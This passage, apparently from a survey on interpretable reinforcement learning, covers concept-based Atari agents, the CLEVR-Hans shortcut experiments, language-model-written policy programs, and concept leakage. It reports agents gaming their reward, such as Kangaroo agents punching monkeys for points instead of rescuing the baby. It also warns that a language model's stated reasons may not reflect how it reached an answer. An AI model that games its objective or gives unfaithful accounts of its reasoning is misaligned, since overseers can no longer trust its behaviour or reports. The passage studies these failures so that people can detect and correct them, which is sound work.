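Readability does not seem to lower the scores. The table gives average scores for six of the nine games. For the middle column, the researchers removed concepts they considered unimportant and, in some games, added extra rewards.

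| Game | Concept-based agent | Concept-based agent with expert guidance | Pixel-based network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 |

However, the comparison favors the concept-based agents. On an older version of the games, the researchers' pixel-based networks scored 10,433 in Asterix and 13,297 in Kangaroo, so the networks in the table were probably far from their best. The concept-based agents also received almost perfect object lists from the console's memory and didn't have to find the objects in the image. A readable policy can match a network under these conditions, but longer training or messier images might change the outcome.

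The benefit is clearer in the repairs people can make after reading the policy. To repair the Pong agent, Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent's paddle from its list of objects and retrained the agent. It then scored as well as before and could also play when that paddle was invisible. In Kangaroo, where the player is supposed to rescue a baby, the trees showed that agents stayed on the bottom floor punching monkeys for points. With an extra reward for moving towards the baby, the agents completed the level.

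A policy that people can read isn't necessarily a good one. A decision tree can state a shortcut in plain words, but someone still has to notice it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested trained agents on altered Atari games, most of them easier than the originals. In one, the player crosses a road where all the cars have stopped. Human players did better on 13 of 15 such variants. Nearly all the agents did worse overall, including the concept-based ones, although their performance fell by only about 20%, the smallest drop of any type. Colour changes hardly affected them, but changes to how the game works often did.

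### The grey cube

A saliency map can't show some shortcuts, because the shortcut and the legitimate feature occupy the same pixels. To demonstrate this, *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) introduces CLEVR-Hans, a set of images of simple 3D shapes that vary in size, colour, material and position. An image belongs to the first class if it contains a large cube and a large cylinder, but in every training image of that class the large cube is grey. In training images of the second class, a small sphere is always metal, which is also irrelevant to the class. The third class has no such shortcut. In the test images, the colour of the cube and the material of the sphere vary at random.

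A network that has learned "large cube" and one that has learned "grey cube" should both produce a map that is bright over the cube, so the map would not show which concept the network had learned. The researchers also trained a network with an added penalty whenever its Grad-CAM map strayed from the relevant objects. This improved the maps but barely changed accuracy on the test images.

They compared this network with a two-part model. One part converts the image into a table with a row for each object and columns for attributes such as "cube", "large" and "grey". The other part, also a neural network, classifies the image from the table. The explanation scores the importance of every entry in the table, so a user can see that "grey" scores high and mark it as irrelevant. Further training then penalises the model for giving importance to that entry.

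| Model | Accuracy with the shortcut present | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Image network | 99.6% | 70.3% |
| Image network, corrected through its maps | 99.7% | 70.8% |
| Two-part model | 98.6% | 81.7% |
| Two-part model, corrected through its attributes | 100.0% | 91.3% |

The two-part model also learned the shortcut, though it was less badly affected. Symbols made the error visible and correctable but did not prevent it. The corrections were also ideal, because the researchers simulated the user by supplying the true rules for each class.

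A cruder correction had mixed results. When the researchers told the model only that grey never matters, accuracy on the first class rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but average accuracy across all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Average accuracy on the other two classes must therefore have fallen, from about 96% to 83%. The results varied a good deal between runs, but a true, easily stated correction can evidently have side effects.

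Stammer and colleagues calculated the scores for attributes with Integrated Gradients, the same method others use for pixels, so their experiment is good evidence that maps are shallow in large part because of the variables they use. But the scores still don't form a rule. They show that "grey" counted towards the first class, but a user has to guess what the model would do with a blue cube.

### Policies written as code

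A program is a more flexible symbolic policy than a decision tree because it can store values and repeat steps. Until recently, researchers usually had to design a small, specialized language and search for a good program in it. *DiPRL* (2026) acknowledges that if the best strategy needs something the language lacks, such as a loop, the search may return a readable program that plays worse.

Language models can write policies in an ordinary programming language. In *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a model write Python programs for two standard tasks, driving a car around a racetrack and landing a spacecraft. Their system ran each program, made a picture of its behavior, and gave the picture and the code back to the model for improvement. It kept the best 16 programs and continued for 2,000 requests to the model.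 On new racetracks, the final programs scored 96.4 out of 100 on average, compared with 94.5 for networks trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. On new spacecraft landings, the programs scored 0.82 and the networks 0.85.

Other work extends this to more games. *Code to Control* (2026) reports that model-written programs beat PPO on all six Atari games tested when PPO had 100,000 training steps, and on three of them when PPO had far more. In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026), a model revises a program between attempts at an unfamiliar game, and the program alone reacts to the screen during play. This made more progress than having a model choose the actions directly, in all five categories of games. *AutoHarness* (2026) compares finished programs with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting on 16 one-player text games. The programs did better on three games, worse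 on five and equally well on eight, at almost no cost per game. Programs for two-player games are harder to write because a good move depends on what the opponent will do. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and proposes having a coding agent write the policy after reading the environment's source code.

So making a policy readable doesn't always make it perform much worse, at least in games. It is less certain that people can read the programs. Hu and colleagues showed theirs to 20 graduate students with backgrounds in computer science, who reported that they could understand the code. But people also felt they understood the loan model before they had to predict its answers. A better test would have been to ask the students what the car would do on an unfamiliar bend.

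Length is a more basic problem. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which trains readable programs to schedule work, concedes that people find large programs hard to understand. It limits its programs to a depth of four levels, which may reduce their performance. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), coding agents wrote policies for cooperative games such as the card game Hanabi, and the researchers used GPT-6 Astra to help interpret them. Relying on another AI model to interpret a program loses some of the benefit of writing it in symbols, but code still has an advantage over a network's weights because a person can run any part of it separately.

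#### The code and the comments

A language model's written explanation of a policy needs the same scrutiny as any other description added afterwards. The programs from Hu and colleagues come with comments and a short summary of the intended strategy, and the students found the comments especially helpful. But comments don't affect how a program runs. Suppose a comment reads "slow down before sharp bends", while the code slows the car whenever the road ahead looks narrow. On most tracks, the car will behave as the comment describes. A reader who trusts the comment will be wrong about a narrow straight, and may not check the code because the comment is so clear.

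The same risk arises when a model explains a program that it didn't write. *Scheduling That Speaks* includes a test in which ChatGPT-4.1 described a scheduling program in words and could identify which features mattered to its conditions. A reader can check that description against the program, but when a language model explains its own answer, there is no short program to check. The explanation comes from the same opaque network as the answer, and nothing ensures that it describes how the network reached that answer. The remedy is to treat the stated reason as a hypothesis, change the thing it mentions, and see whether the answer changes as it should.

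### When the symbols mislead

Any symbolic explanation is limited by its vocabulary. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that for any finite set of states and actions, some set of concepts describes the task exactly. But their proof gives every state its own concept, so it doesn't show whether a short list of familiar concepts is enough in practice.

Their method raises an alarm if no candidate survives. This safeguard is sensible, but it fails if a wrong concept fits nearly as well as the missing one. Suppose someone looks for a rule to describe the pixel-based Pong agent, using a vocabulary that includes the ball but omits the opponent's paddle. The rule "move towards the height of the ball" would fit ordinary play almost perfectly, so the method would raise no alarm. Kambhampati and colleagues warn of a similar error when a machine interprets people's behaviour with an incomplete list of concepts.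 They suggest that the machine should always keep some doubt about its best hypothesis.

Even with a good vocabulary, the classifiers that detect its concepts sometimes make mistakes. Suppose a classifier misses a concept in 1% of the states where it is present. The chance of no mistakes in 100 such states is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so a search that drops a candidate after a single absence would reject the true precondition 63% of the time. Sreedharan and colleagues had this problem in their experiments and switched to a version that lowers a candidate's probability after an absence and drops the candidate only when its probability falls below 1%.

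Agents can also learn to cope with noisy symbols. Delfosse and colleagues hid 5% of the objects at random and shifted the rest by a few pixels. The agents learned about as well as they did without the noise in every game except Kangaroo. However, these agents were neural networks, and a decision tree with sharp thresholds might be more fragile.

#### Concepts that carry something else

The concepts in a concept bottleneck are often scores between 0 and 1, and a score can carry information that the concept's name doesn't describe, which is called leakage. Suppose the first part of a model gives "stripes" a score of 0.9 for zebras and 0.8 for tigers. The second part can tell the animals apart by checking whether the score is above 0.85. The explanation is "stripes: yes" in both cases, although the decision depends on something about the animals that has no name in the vocabulary.

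Rounding the scores to yes or no can reduce leakage, but it may lower accuracy if the vocabulary is too small. Training the two parts separately can also help, because the first is then not rewarded for passing extra information to the second. Little can leak through the relations in the Atari agents because they come from fixed formulas. Delfosse and colleagues also decided against a channel for unnamed information, which an earlier concept-based design included as an option. Such a channel can improve performance, but then the named concepts no longer account for the whole decision.

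A model can also give the right answers with the wrong concepts. Suppose a self-driving car has the rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian" and learns to detect each one only from whether stopping was correct. The detector named "red light" could learn to respond to pedestrians, and the one named "pedestrian" to red lights. The car would still stop correctly, because swapping the two parts of an "or" doesn't change the result, but it would give the wrong reason. If someone then added the rule "sound the horn if there is a pedestrian", the car would sound its horn at red lights.

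These errors are called reasoning shortcuts. A model can make them and still score perfectly on the original task, but researchers can detect them by using labelled examples of each concept or by testing each detector on its own. Stammer and colleagues guarded against them by using a detector already trained on labelled attributes. Their model detected the concept "grey" correctly but took a shortcut in how it used it.

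#### Skills without words

Some decisions may have no good description in familiar words. People learned to sort two families of leaves with the help of saliency maps, for example, but an untrained person can't say what separates the families. Kambhampati and colleagues accept this limit but still want a symbolic channel in addition to images and demonstrations, and they give saliency maps a modest role in extending it. If the system can't explain a decision with its current vocabulary, it can highlight the part of the image that seems to matter and ask a person to name what is there. If people have no concept for it either, the system may have to teach them one, as in the work with AlphaZero.

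Blüml and colleagues mention hybrid agents that combine symbolic rules with a neural network. The rules may explain why such an agent went to fetch a key but not how it timed a jump. That would be enough for many purposes, provided the explanation makes clear which behavior the rules don't explain.

### A map and a rule for the same move

Pong allows a direct comparison between a saliency map and a rule. Suppose a pixel-based agent moves its paddle up, and the saliency map is bright over the ball and both paddles. A concept-based agent's decision tree can be simplified to the rule "move up if the opponent's paddle is higher than mine, and down if it is lower". The table compares the two explanations using the four questions from the checklist for depth.

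| Question | Saliency map | Symbolic rule |
|---|---|---|
| Which variables does it use? | Pixels, which the viewer has to group into objects | The heights of the two paddles |
| For what range of cases does it hold? | One frame | Any frame in which both paddles are visible |
| How accurate is it when someone changes the game? | It makes no definite prediction | It predicts bad play if the opponent's paddle stops following the ball, and play does get worse |
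| What is the contrast? | None | Up rather than down, because the opponent's paddle is higher rather than lower |

The test in the third row comes from a variant in which the opponent freezes after returning the ball. It is more informative than making the paddle invisible, because it removes only the paddle's link to the ball and leaves the agent a paddle to follow.

The rule comes almost directly from the computation that the concept-based agent runs, but for the pixel-based agent it is a hypothesis taken from a different agent. The experiments show that the pixel-based agent depends on the opponent's paddle, but it may combine the paddle with the ball in a way the rule leaves out. One could test this by placing the ball and the opponent's paddle at many heights and recording which way the agent moves.

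The form of the rule doesn't make it true either. "Move up if the ball is higher than my paddle" has variables that are just as abstract, covers just as many frames and has an equally clear contrast. It would also predict nearly every move in an ordinary game, failing only when someone separates the ball from the opponent's paddle.
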